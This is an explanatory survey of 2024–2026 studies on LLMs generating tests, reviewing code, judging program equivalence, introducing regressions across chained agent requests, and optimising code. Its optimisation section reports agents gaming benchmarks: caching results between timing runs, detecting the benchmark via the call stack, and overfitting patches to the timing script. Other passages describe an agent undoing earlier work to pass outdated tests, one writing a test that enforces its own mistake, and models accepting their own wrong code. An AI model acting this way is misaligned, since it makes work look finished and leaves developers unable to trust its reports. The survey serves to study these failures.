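A test generator can give the opposite result if it keeps tests that fail. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, had eight models write tests for short Java and Python programs. For each model, they kept only the programs on which all of its tests passed. They then made small changes to these programs and asked the same model, in a fresh session, to write tests for the changed versions. The model was allowed to repair tests that did not compile, but not to revise tests that compiled and then failed.

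The study covered 22,374 changed programs. Some changes altered behaviour, such as replacing `+` with `-`, while others preserved it, such as renaming a variable or adding an empty `else`.

| Program | Tests that pass | Line coverage | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% (by selection) | 79.3% | 76.1% |
| Behaviour changed | 66.5% | 67.4% | 60.6% |
| Behaviour preserved | 78.9% | 73.7% | 69.2% |

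One of the original programs reads `n` strings and counts the distinct ones. The researchers changed its loop from `range(n)` to `range(n - 1)`, so it ignores the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings that expects 10, but the changed program prints 9. Of the 23,977 tests that failed on programs with changed behaviour, 23,737 (99%), like this one, ran the changed code and passed on the original program. The failures make up 20% of the 119,163 tests written for these programs, so the 66.5% pass rate is probably an average across programs rather than across all tests.

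Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models rely on programs they saw in training instead of reasoning about the code in front of them. That may be right, but the models had no description of what each program was for. A model that saw `range(n - 1)` might reasonably have taken it for a mistake. If it had been one, the test expecting 10 would have revealed the fault, which is what a developer needs from a test. Under the rule that keeps only passing tests, the model would have had to change the 10 to a 9 for the test to be kept.

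The drop after behaviour-preserving changes is harder to justify, because the right answers had not changed. Part of the drop probably comes from how the researchers selected the programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had to attempt 2,155 Python programs to get 100 on which all its tests passed. Some of those 100 successes were probably lucky, so a second attempt at the same programs would probably have produced some failures too.

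Rewriting the tests after each edit also loses old ones. After changes that kept the program's behaviour the same, an average of 10.9 of a model's earlier tests had no new test that ran the same lines. The new tests also covered less of the program. Developers who use a model to extend a test suite should therefore keep the old tests and add to them.

### Reviewing code

A model can also read a program and decide whether it meets a written requirement. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six recent models on short Python and Java programs, each in a correct and a buggy version. One prompt asked for only a verdict, and another also asked for an explanation and a fix. The study repeats earlier work by Jin and Chen, in which asking for an explanation and a fix made models reject many more correct programs.

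A useful review looks like this. A function should compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers by calling itself with smaller ones, but its arguments are in the wrong order:

```python
return gcd(a % b, b)    # program under review
return gcd(b, a % b)    # Claude Haiku 5.5's fix
```

Claude Haiku 5.5 traced `gcd(35, 21)` to `gcd(14, 21)` and pointed out that the next call would repeat the same arguments. A developer can check each step of this trace. With the fix, the function returns 7.

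The six models rarely missed a planted bug. When asked to explain and fix, they accepted only 0.8% of buggy programs, and their fixes passed the tests for 93.1% of the buggy programs they rejected. They also rejected 16.0% of the programs labelled correct, compared with 10.6% when they gave only a verdict.

Farrag found that the released tests for one benchmark, MBPP, defined their checks but never called them, so every MBPP program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. Before the main experiment, Farrag ran all the programs against the strongest public tests and removed any whose label disagreed with the results.

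When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, a tool can test the rejection by running both versions on the same inputs. Farrag did this for 195 rejections of Python programs that still counted as correct.

| Comparison | Rejections |
|---|---|
| Same outputs on every generated input | 39 |
| Different outputs on at least one input | 82 |
| The rejected program failed on an input that the fix could handle | 35 |
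| The fix failed where the rejected program did not | 23 |
| Inconclusive | 16 |

In the 39 cases with identical outputs, the reviewer had probably objected to working code. The fix and the rejected program behaved differently in 117 cases, 82 with different outputs and 35 with failures. If the labels had been right, most of those differences would have been errors in the fix, so Farrag checked the written requirements. In 64 of the 82 cases with different outputs, the requirement allowed the input. It supported the fix's output in 57 of those 64 cases and the rejected program's in only two. Most of the 35 failures also occurred on inputs that the requirement allowed.

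After further checks, Farrag found faults in 79 of the 424 Python and Java programs labelled correct. These programs had passed because the benchmark's tests never tried inputs such as very large integers, negative numbers or arrays with repeated values. One program was supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For 7 it returned 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7.

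With corrected labels, the models rejected 5.9% of correct programs when asked to explain and fix, and 3.7% when they gave only a verdict. These rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for faults mainly in programs that a model had rejected. When the models offered fixes for programs that remained classed as correct, 28.9% of the fixed versions failed the tests or did not run.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when most code is correct. If 10 of every 100 programs are buggy, a reviewer with these rates catches 9.9 of them but also rejects 5.3 correct ones, so about a third of its rejections are mistaken. Stronger models may raise fewer false alarms. On the labels used in the main experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

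The ability to run code helps only if the reviewer runs the program under review. Farrag gave OpenAI's Codex agent 300 of the Python programs and let it run them. Codex accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct (18.2%). It used commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of these it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. Running only the fix can show that the fix works, but not that the original program was broken.

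These reviewers checked short programs with clear requirements, and they had not written the bugs themselves. A model that misread a request while editing might misread it the same way while reviewing, which this experiment can't measure.

### Judging whether two versions are equivalent

A model that compares two versions of the code does not need a written requirement, because the old version defines the right behaviour. Early results were poor. In *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024) built SeqCoBench, a collection of program pairs, by editing short Python functions from MBPP. Some edits preserved behaviour, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, while others changed it, such as replacing `and` with `or`. Most of the models they tested, small open ones such as Llama 2 and StarCoder2, separated the two kinds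 no better than formulas that measure text similarity.

That result is out of date for short functions with one simple edit. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini, released in 2025, correctly judged 97% of 500 sampled SeqCoBench pairs.

Larger restructuring is harder. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on its benchmark of 2,400 pairs of programs, which covers six kinds of difference. Half the pairs are equivalent, so guessing scores 50%. The best model, o3-mini, scored 78.0% overall.

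| How the equivalent pairs differ | Language | o3-mini's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed variables | Python | 88.2% |
| Instructions replaced by a faster sequence | x86-64 assembly | 84.5% |
| Different algorithms | Python | 84.2% |
| Different algorithms and renamed variables | Python | 83.2% |
| Code with no effect removed | C | 68.8% |
| Loops and memory use reorganised | CUDA, for graphics processors | 59.0% |

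In the CUDA category, o3-mini recognised only 27.5% of the equivalent pairs. It rejected 90.5% of the non-equivalent ones, but those pairs came from different programs, so the result doesn't show whether it would notice a small fault. Li and colleagues tested this on one equivalent pair that o3-mini had judged correctly. The faster version contains two instructions that make parallel threads wait for one another before they read or overwrite shared data. The researchers removed one, then the other. Each removal creates a bug, but o3-mini still called the programs equivalent both times. It changed its answer after a hint that synchronisation was missing.

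Sun and colleagues collected solutions that people had written independently for programming competitions in C++, Java and Python, and treated two solutions as equivalent if both had passed the competition's tests. When both programs were in the same language, o4-mini recognised between 80% and 84% of equivalent pairs and between 83% and 93% of non-equivalent ones. Both rates matter because a model can score well on one by always giving the same answer. Mistral 7B, for example, recognised every equivalent pair but only 2% to 3% of the non-equivalent ones.

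The share of non-equivalent pairs that o4-mini wrongly accepted as equivalent rose from 5.5% on the easiest problems to 33.3% on the hardest. The model was also more likely to make this mistake when the two programs had a similar structure. This is a concern for edited code, which usually resembles the original closely. However, o4-mini's score on SeqCoBench suggests that similarity is less of a problem in very short functions.

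o4-mini also gave inconsistent answers for 18% of 900 comparisons when the researchers put each one to it three times. They then gave 81 pairs that it had repeatedly misjudged to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, and both models also got 24 of them wrong. However, of 72 apparent errors that the researchers examined closely, 17 came from problems with the labels.

Newer models can still reach a correct verdict through a faulty argument. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 correctly called two programs equivalent, but its explanation relied on two variables having the same values in both programs at a point where only one program had reset them.

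A model that can run code can search for an input on which the two versions differ and report the outputs, instead of only giving a verdict. For the version of `dedupe` that uses `list(set(xs))`, a single call with `[3, 1, 2]` is enough to show a difference. Anyone can repeat that call, so the result can be checked without trusting the model. If the search finds no difference, the versions may still differ on inputs the model didn't try.

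## How often do coding agents break features that worked?

A single change by a coding agent seldom breaks working behaviour, but projects go through many changes and agents rarely notice what they have broken. The most detailed measurements come from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, in which Alejandro Cuadron and Arpit Gupta of Amazon gave ten models long sequences of requests. About one request in 40 broke a test that had passed before. After 20 requests, 23% to 43% of the sequences had at least one regression, depending on the model.

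### Twenty requests on one code base

The benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 *chains* of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request comes from consecutive commits in which the developers edited both the code and its tests. A model wrote each request's description from the new tests, without seeing the developers' code. The developers' changes pass every hidden test at every step, so each chain has a working solution.

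The agent gets one request at a time and works on the code it left after the previous one. Each request starts a new conversation, so the agent can learn about its earlier work only from the code and its history. After each request, the grader runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, along with the project's original tests. It skips tests of behaviour that the developers later changed on purpose. The agent is never shown the results, and the next request follows even if the last one failed.

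A chain is complete if the final code passes every hidden test that still applies, so an agent can break something, repair it later, and still complete the chain. A stricter measure requires every request to pass at its own step and no test that has passed to fail later. In the table, the first three columns show averages over eight attempts at each chain, and the last column covers only the first attempt.

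| Model | Chains complete | Complete with no failure on the way | Chains with a regression | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 75.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 73.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 73.9% |
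| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% | 66.2% |

On average, the models completed 51% of chains. They completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 66% to 84% of the requests within chains. Most of that gap comes from old failures, because a request doesn't count as completed while a test from an earlier request is still failing, even if the agent did the new work correctly. New failures appeared in 8.6% of requests, while another 18.3% had only old ones. The last column therefore describes the state of the project more than the agent's skill at each request.

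### How small failure rates add up

Suppose each request has a 4% chance of going wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 succeed is

0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44,

so 56% of chains would contain at least one failure.

| Failure rate per request | No failure after 5 requests | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 4% | 82% | 66% | 44% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 6% | 73% | 54% | 29% |

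In real chains that had not yet failed, about 3% to 6% of requests caused the first failure, and this rate rose little as the chains went on. A constant rate for each model predicts its share of failure-free chains to within three percentage points.

In the study's main comparison, agents completed 95% of single requests but only 51% of chains. By the same arithmetic, twenty independent requests with a 95% success rate would all succeed only 36% of the time, so a large drop would occur even if long projects posed no special difficulty. The agents completed more than 36% of chains partly because they repaired some mistakes before the end.

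The 4% is also an average over easy and hard requests. On the first attempt, all ten models completed the same 46 of the 280 chains, and no model completed 44 of the others. When two models both failed a chain, they first failed on the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

### What the agents broke

Cuadron and Gupta used a model to classify the failures, and it labelled 37% to 55% of each tested model's first failures as regressions. The test results alone give a similar figure, 44% across all models. In 85% of these regressions, the agent broke a test that an earlier request in the same chain had added or changed, typically three requests back. In 38.5% of all first failures, the new feature passed its tests and only older behaviour broke, so testing just the new feature would not have caught the failure.

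One example comes from cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 added three *decorators*, lines written above a function to register it or modify it. Request 9 asked for the decorators to work together on one function. In simplified form:

```python
# request 8: this alone registers a command
@app.argument("name")
def greet(): ...

# request 9: the decorators can be combined
@app.command("greet")
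@app.argument("name")
def greet(): ...
```

GPT-5.6 saw in the project's history that the decorators dated from the latest change and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". But it had written that contract itself for request 8. For request 9, it rewrote `argument` to only store information for `command` to use. A decorator used alone then no longer registered anything, so two tests from request 8 failed. Four other models broke the same two tests on their first attempt. Request 9 did not mention decorators used alone, which probably contributed to these failures.

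In another chain, hiding the developers' updated tests contributed to a regression. An early request changed an output format in lkml, a library for a data-modelling language, from `name: {` to `name {`, but the visible tests still required the colon. Two requests later, while adding an unrelated method, Claude Fable 5 restored the colon after those outdated tests failed. This made all the visible tests pass but undid the earlier change. Fable 5 repaired the damage three requests later.

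Developers normally update tests together with the code, which would have prevented this mistake. In a separate experiment, showing agents the tests from earlier requests raised success on the next request by four to five points for the two models with usable results. BOBA-Bench may therefore overstate how often agents would break features in a project with up-to-date tests. A second model also reran doubtful cases and attributed 795 of the 4,787 new failures (17%) to tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it, so these may not be the agents' mistakes. But the benchmark can't count regressions in behaviour that no test covers.

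### Building on an unnoticed mistake

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but this did little to prevent failures. Submissions that followed a passing test run failed the request's hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point in the first attempts, only 27% passed again later in the chain.

Models may do worse on later requests because an agent wrote the existing code or because that code contains a mistake. Cuadron and Gupta separated these explanations with two sets of controls. In the first, models attempted the same request on the developers' code and on agent-written code that had passed all its hidden tests. Across eleven models, success averaged about one point lower on the agent-written code, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. This comparison excludes projects where the agent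 never produced passing code, which made up 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, depending on the model.

In the second, the agent continued after wrongly submitting a request as complete. The researchers counted only failures of the next request's own tests, so the earlier mistake couldn't count twice. To check whether requests that follow a failure are harder, they also had three of the models attempt the same requests on the developers' code.

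| Model | Next request fails after a success | Next request fails after an unnoticed mistake | The same requests fail on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

Comparing the last two columns is fairer than comparing the first two. The requests after a mistake were harder for Fable 5 and Astra even on correct code, so the first two columns would exaggerate the mistake's effect on those models. In the last two columns, the mistake added about 15 percentage points to Astra's failure rate and 19 to Kimi's. Fable 5's increase of about 9 points could be due to chance.

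### Can a reviewer or a warning help?

A second agent that reviews the code before the next request may not catch the mistake. Each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 implementations from the benchmark, half of them wrong, and could write and run tests. On average, their verdicts were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but it accepted 77% of the wrong implementations and rejected 8% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of the wrong ones but rejected 58% of the correct ones.

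In Farrag's study of short programs, reviewers missed fewer than 1% of planted bugs. The wrong implementations in BOBA-Bench were probably much harder to spot, because they were part of whole projects and an agent had already checked each one and submitted it as complete. Farrag's experiment could not show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes, but the BOBA-Bench experiment offers some evidence. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations and 37% to 52% of other models'.

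Cuadron and Gupta then tested a minimal outside check. If any of the chain's hidden tests failed after a request, the agent was told that verification had failed, but not which test, and got one chance to repair the code before the next request. The table compares single attempts with and without this check.

| Model | Chains complete: no message | Chains complete: message | Chains with a regression: no message | Chains with a regression: message |
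|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 44.6% | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 46.8% | 43.2% | 47.9% |
| Average of all ten | 51% | 59% | 35% | 41% |

Completion rose for every model, but so did the share of chains in which a working test broke. The agent makes each repair in a fresh conversation, so it must first work out what its earlier code was meant to do, and it sometimes breaks something else. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its mistakes when told which tests had failed, and 16.8% when told only that something had failed. But the more specific message also led more repair rounds to break a working test, 12.0% compared with 7.2%.

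These messages came from hidden tests that real users do not have. A person trying out a new feature could send similar messages but would sometimes be wrong. In 100 chains with Claude Opus 5.5, completion was 69% with no messages and 76% with accurate ones. When the researchers also rejected half of the correct submissions at random, completion fell to 67%.

### Is agent-written code a worse base?

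Two other studies compare later work on agent-written and human-written code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, which has 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts each later task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from its own earlier changes. The study used five coding systems, each with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

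Across 1,996 such pairs, the agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own changes. When all tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, the success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. In 68% of cases, the agent's own code already failed an earlier test before the new task began. Pan and colleagues call these inherited failures, but many are unfinished work rather than regressions. In 28% of them, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task.

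An inherited mistake can spread into new code. In one project, unidiff, the agent had to add a function that reads a set of code changes from a piece of text:

```python
return cls(StringIO(data))       # developers: read the text like a file
return cls(diff.splitlines())    # agent: split it, losing the line endings
```

The agent's version failed its hidden tests. The next task was to make the class itself accept text, and the agent reused its line-splitting code and failed again. When it started from the developers' version instead, the same agent used `StringIO` and passed.

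When the agent's earlier code passed all earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. In 619 such cases, after removing tasks that the earlier changes had already solved, the success rate, counting the earlier tests, was 2.7 points higher on the agent's code. The 95% confidence interval, −0.5 to +6.1, includes no difference. *Everything but the Software* (2026) notes that these cases were selected, not repaired at random, so they can't show how much repairing broken code would help. BOBA-Bench tested this more directly. After the agent received the failure message and one chance to repair its mistake, the next request failed 6 to 11 points less often than without the message, counting both successful and unsuccessful repairs.

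SWE-Maintain also measures regressions more directly. Starting from the developers' code, which passed every earlier test, the agents solved about 46% of the new tasks, but only 33.6% of their attempts solved the task and kept every earlier test passing. About a quarter of the successful changes therefore broke something that had worked. This rate is much higher than in BOBA-Bench, where only 2.5% of all requests broke a working test. The studies used different models, and the instructions in SWE-Maintain are far shorter (a median of 24 words, compared with 493), so its agents had less information about what the code should do.

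*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found more signs of a disadvantage for agent code. Its method, CodeThread, removes the bodies of selected functions from a project and has an agent write new ones. A second task then starts from either the agent's functions or the original human ones. The agent's functions must pass the existing tests but not already solve the second task. The study covers four older models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5) on four benchmarks.

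Success was lower on the agent's code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, higher in three and unchanged in one. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. Each task ran only once per version, so small differences may be due to chance, and one benchmark had only 16 tasks on which all four models could be compared.

Changes to input checks or error handling predicted which version would succeed, but the length and complexity of the agent's first change did not. For example, an agent might return `None` where the original function raised an error. Among the tasks where only one version succeeded, the odds that it was the human-based version were 1.83 times as high when the agent had made such a change. But a model judge traced only about a fifth of the failures it examined to such a change.

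These changes alter behaviour, even though the existing tests missed them. So part of the disadvantage in CodeThread may come from undetected regressions rather than poorly structured code.

| Study | What the agent's code had passed | Success on agent code minus success on human code |
|---|---|---|
| BOBA-Bench | Hidden tests for each earlier request | −3.6 to +0.8 points, by model |
| SWE-Maintain | Hidden tests for each earlier task | +2.7 points |
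| CodeThread | The project's existing tests | −13.1 to +6.2 points, by model and benchmark |

The two studies with newer models and hidden tests for every earlier task found little or no disadvantage once agent code passed those tests. It isn't clear how much of the contrast with CodeThread comes from the newer models and how much from the tests. Code that passes can still lead to failures later. In one SWE-Maintain project, an agent adapted part of a program to Python 3 and passed the tests for two tasks in a row, but it had changed only the lines those tests used. By the third task, other code needed the same change, and eight of that task's ten tests failed.

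### Removing obsolete code

Agents can also break some features while successfully repairing others. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took code that developers had deleted from 34 popular Python projects and put it back into newer versions, where it made passing tests fail. Agents had to find and remove the obsolete code without deleting anything still in use. Undoing the insertion solves each task, but requires deleting an average of 257 lines across 16 files.

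The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, fully solved 23% of the 200 tasks. Across all the models, 115 of 1,400 runs (8%) broke a test file that had passed before. In 72 of those runs, the agent also repaired at least one failing test file. If runs were scored only by the tests they repaired, these 72 would therefore count as progress despite the test files they broke.

The 8% probably understates the damage, because the study counts whole test files. On average, 39 of the 70 test files in a task failed from the start. If an agent further damaged behaviour that only those files test, the study would not count it as a regression.

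In one run, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current version still needed, then wrote a test that checked only that the method was gone. The new test passed because of the mistake, while an existing test that called the method failed. Test generators can also produce tests that enforce faults in this way.

### Evidence from deployed software

None of these studies measures how often an agent's change causes a failure for real users. Developers may review the change, run more tests or release it to a few users first, and some regressions will affect nobody. Other failures appear only with real data or traffic, which benchmarks do not reproduce.

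Changes that developers have accepted into real projects provide closer evidence. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agent Debt Is Broken Behavior, Not Messy Code* (2026), an AI-written magazine article, describes a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues of 6,774 accepted pull requests from agents. According to the article, the odds that one of these needed a confirmed follow-up fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests. The rate for agents depends on the rate for humans, which this ratio doesn't give. If 10% of human pull requests needed a fix, about 15% of agent pull requests would, but if 1% did, only about 1.6% would. A follow-up fix may also complete an unfinished feature rather than repair something that used to work.

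Comparisons between agents also have to account for how much each agent changes. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined pull requests from five agents and found that the median pull request from Claude Code changed 495 lines, far more than those from the other agents. Larger changes have more opportunities to break something, so one agent's higher failure rate could partly reflect larger tasks.

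An incident report can establish that a model's edit caused a particular outage, but it can't show how common such outages are. Surveys on whether AI has caused outages record engineers' impressions, and a company that runs one has an interest in the answer if it sells debugging tools. Measuring the rate would require a record of every change released over some period, including those that caused no trouble, and whether an agent or a person wrote each one. Investigators would then have to trace each failure to the change that introduced it, for example by running the failing case on the versions just before and just after that change. This test would also show whether the behaviour had worked before.

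The total number of changes matters as much as the number of regressions. If agents wrote 80% of a company's changes and caused 70% of its regressions, their changes would, on average, be less likely to cause a regression than those written by people.

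## What goes wrong when a model is asked to make code faster?

Faster code often relies on a condition that the original code did not need, such as input that is already sorted or data that stays the same between calls. If a model assumes such a condition and a caller violates it, the change causes a regression. Models also tune code to the one workload used for timing. Many of their changes preserve behaviour without making the code faster.

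Asking a model for faster code may be no riskier than asking for other changes. In Dristi and Dwyer's fuzzing study, models changed what the code did about as often when asked to simplify it as when asked to speed it up. But an optimisation may be correct only under an unstated condition, and a test can reveal this only if its input breaks that condition.

### Conditions behind faster code

This C function multiplies every number in an array by the same factor:

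```c
void scale(float *xs, const float *factor, int n) {
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        xs[i] = xs[i] * *factor;
}
```

Suppose a loop multiplies each element of the array `xs` by `*factor`, which it reads from memory every time. Reading `*factor` once before the loop would be faster, but this is correct only if `factor` does not point into the array. If `xs` holds 2, 3 and 4, and `factor` points to its first element, the original loop changes that element to 4, then multiplies the others by 4, which gives 4, 12 and 16. The faster version multiplies every element by 2, which gives 4, 6 and 8.

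A C compiler has to allow for aliases, meaning pointers to the same memory, unless it can rule them out. A programmer or a model can add the keyword `restrict`, which lets the compiler assume there are none. If that assumption is false, the program's behaviour is undefined.

Another common requirement of faster code is sorted input. A linear search checks every item in a list, while a binary search checks the middle item and discards the half that, in a sorted list, cannot contain the target. On `[3, 1, 2]`, a binary search for 3 checks 1, discards everything to its left and never finds the 3.

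Caching, which means storing a result and reusing it, relies on nothing having changed in the meantime. It is also the technique that coding agents use most. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, examined 1,262 performance fixes that agents proposed to public projects, and caching was the main technique in 20% of them. This edit caches the total price of an order:

```python
# before
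def total(order):
    return sum(item.price for item in order.items)

# after
saved = {}
def total(order):
    if order.id not in saved:
        saved[order.id] = sum(item.price for item in order.items)
    return saved[order.id]
```

If a customer has one item for 20 and adds another for 5, the new version still returns a total of 20. A test that creates an order and checks its total once will pass, and so will a test that checks it twice without changing the order.

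A *guard* checks the condition each time the program runs and falls back on the original code if the condition fails. Suppose each order has a version number that goes up whenever someone adds or removes an item:

```python
def total(order):
    version, amount = saved.get(order.id, (None, None))
    if version == order.version:    # guard
        return amount               # fast path
    amount = sum(item.price for item in order.items)   # original code
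    saved[order.id] = (order.version, amount)
    return amount
```

This code detects the added item and recalculates the total. But it still returns an old total if the shop changes the price of an item already in the order, because that doesn't change the version number. A guard also has to take less time than it saves. Checking that a list is sorted means reading the whole list, so doing it before every binary search would take as long as a linear search.

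### Optimisations that compilers miss

The evidence that an optimisation's conditions hold may be outside the code a compiler analyses, for example in a function's callers or documentation, but a language model can read these too. In *Can Large Language Models Recover Semantic Optimization Opportunities That Compilers Miss?* (August 2026), Jiang, Yu and colleagues tested whether models can use such evidence, with 120 C and C++ programs, 20 of them based on real scientific software. Each program had a known optimisation that the compiler had missed. The model had to identify the condition or equivalence that made the optimisation possible, cite evidence for it and write the faster code. If the condition was not guaranteed, the model also had to include a guard and a correct fallback.

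Each of five models answered every case five times, without compiling or running anything.

| Model | Condition identified | Also wrote correct code | Also at least 5% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0% | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0% | 81.3% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 86.0% | 54.8% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.0% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| Ternary Bonsai 27B | 14.8% | 7.7% | 5.0% |

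GPT-5.6 Sol wrote correct code in 569 of the 570 answers in which it had identified the condition. GPT-5.4 mini identified conditions about as often as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it failed to write correct code in more than a third of the answers in which it had identified them.

These results show that a strong model can handle conditional optimisations well when it has the relevant evidence. We can learn less from them about how often a model would assume a false condition, because every case contained a real opportunity to optimise and leaving the code alone was never the best answer. The programs based on real software were also harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate, with speed taken into account, was 67.0% on these, down from 86.6% on the programs written for the benchmark.

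### SWE-fficiency: speeding up Python libraries

A coding agent working on a whole project has to find the slow code and the relevant tests itself. *SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) presents 498 tasks of this kind from nine Python libraries, including NumPy, pandas and scikit-learn. Each comes from a change in which the library's developers made something faster without altering any tests. The agent receives the library as it was before that change and a slow script, and has to speed up the script without breaking the library.

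The benchmark checks for regressions with the library's own tests. Ma and colleagues ran each test suite with a coverage tool and kept the tests that executed lines the developers had changed. They also traced references through the source code to find tests that depend on the changed functions, classes or modules. The average task has about 54,000 of these *covering tests*.

The tests are selected based on the developers' change, but an agent may edit different code. More than 68% of the developers' speed gains came from functions that the agents did not edit. There are so many tests that some will probably also run the code the agent edited, but this is not guaranteed.

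The score for one task is the *speedup ratio*:

speedup ratio = agent's speedup / developers' speedup.

In one pandas task, the developers made the script 20.5 times as fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a fast path for data with no missing values, which made the script 2.3 times as fast, so the ratio of its speedup to the developers' was about 0.11.

A patch that fails any test counts as if the agent had changed nothing, so its speedup is 1 and its score is 1 divided by the developers' speedup. If the developers made the script 1.2 times as fast, a patch that breaks the library scores 0.83, while a correct patch that halves the script's speed scores 0.42. The score is therefore a poor guide to safety, and the share of patches that failed tests is more useful here. The table shows this share for nine of the 15 models.

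| Model | Failed tests | Passed, but slower than before | Passed and faster, but behind the developers | Passed and faster than the developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 9% | 1% | 47% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 3% | 34% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 3% | 36% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 4% | 32% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 19% | 5% | 44% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 19% | 18% | 44% | 18% |
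| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 5% | 33% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 18% | 34% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45% | 12% | 30% | 13% |

Stronger models generally broke fewer tests, though even the best broke something in about one in 11 tasks. These failures are all regressions, because the original code was correct and the models were supposed to keep it correct. The true rates are probably higher, since the developers' changes came without new tests and the existing tests may not cover the conditions that a new fast path relies on.

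Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest overall score, 0.225, where 1 would mean matching the developers. That seems low for a model that beat the developers on 43% of tasks. The benchmark combines the ratios with a *harmonic mean*, which divides the number of tasks by the sum of 1/ratio, and no ratio can count as less than 0.001. If an agent matched the developers on 497 tasks and scored 0.001 on the last one, its overall score would be

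498 / (497 + 1000) ≈ 0.33.

A single task with a ratio of 0.00134 accounts for a third of the sum used to calculate Claude 4.5 Opus's score. Without that task, the score would be about 0.34.

An earlier benchmark, *ECCO* (2024), had suggested a trade-off between speed and correctness. According to Qi and colleagues' summary, repeated refinement made code moderately more efficient but less often correct. In SWE-fficiency, however, the models that most often beat the developers also tended to break fewer tests, so the trade-off may not be inevitable.

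### Code tuned to the timing script

Some patches speed up the script the agent was given but break the library for other users. The pandas function `groupby.apply` splits a table into groups, runs a function on each group and combines the results. Ma and colleagues saw agents change it to return the original table. A shop that used it to total sales by branch would get back the full list of sales.

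In *workload overfitting*, an agent has one example of how people use a library and writes code that works for that example, but not necessarily for other uses. Some patches assumed the exact array shapes or data types in the example script. Some replaced `np.arange`, NumPy's function for generating evenly spaced numbers, for every module in the program.

While Ma and colleagues were developing the benchmark, some agents also tried to store results from one timing run to reuse in the next, or examined the call stack to detect whether the benchmark was running. The benchmark now rejects both tricks.

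Agents often added a narrow shortcut, such as a cache or an early exit, instead of reorganising the slow code. Such a shortcut can be correct, but it makes the code faster only when a certain condition holds, and if the code checks that condition incompletely, it can give wrong results. The developers more often reduced the work per element or moved loops into compiled code, which helps on a wider range of inputs.

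### How GSO and SWE-Perf check correctness

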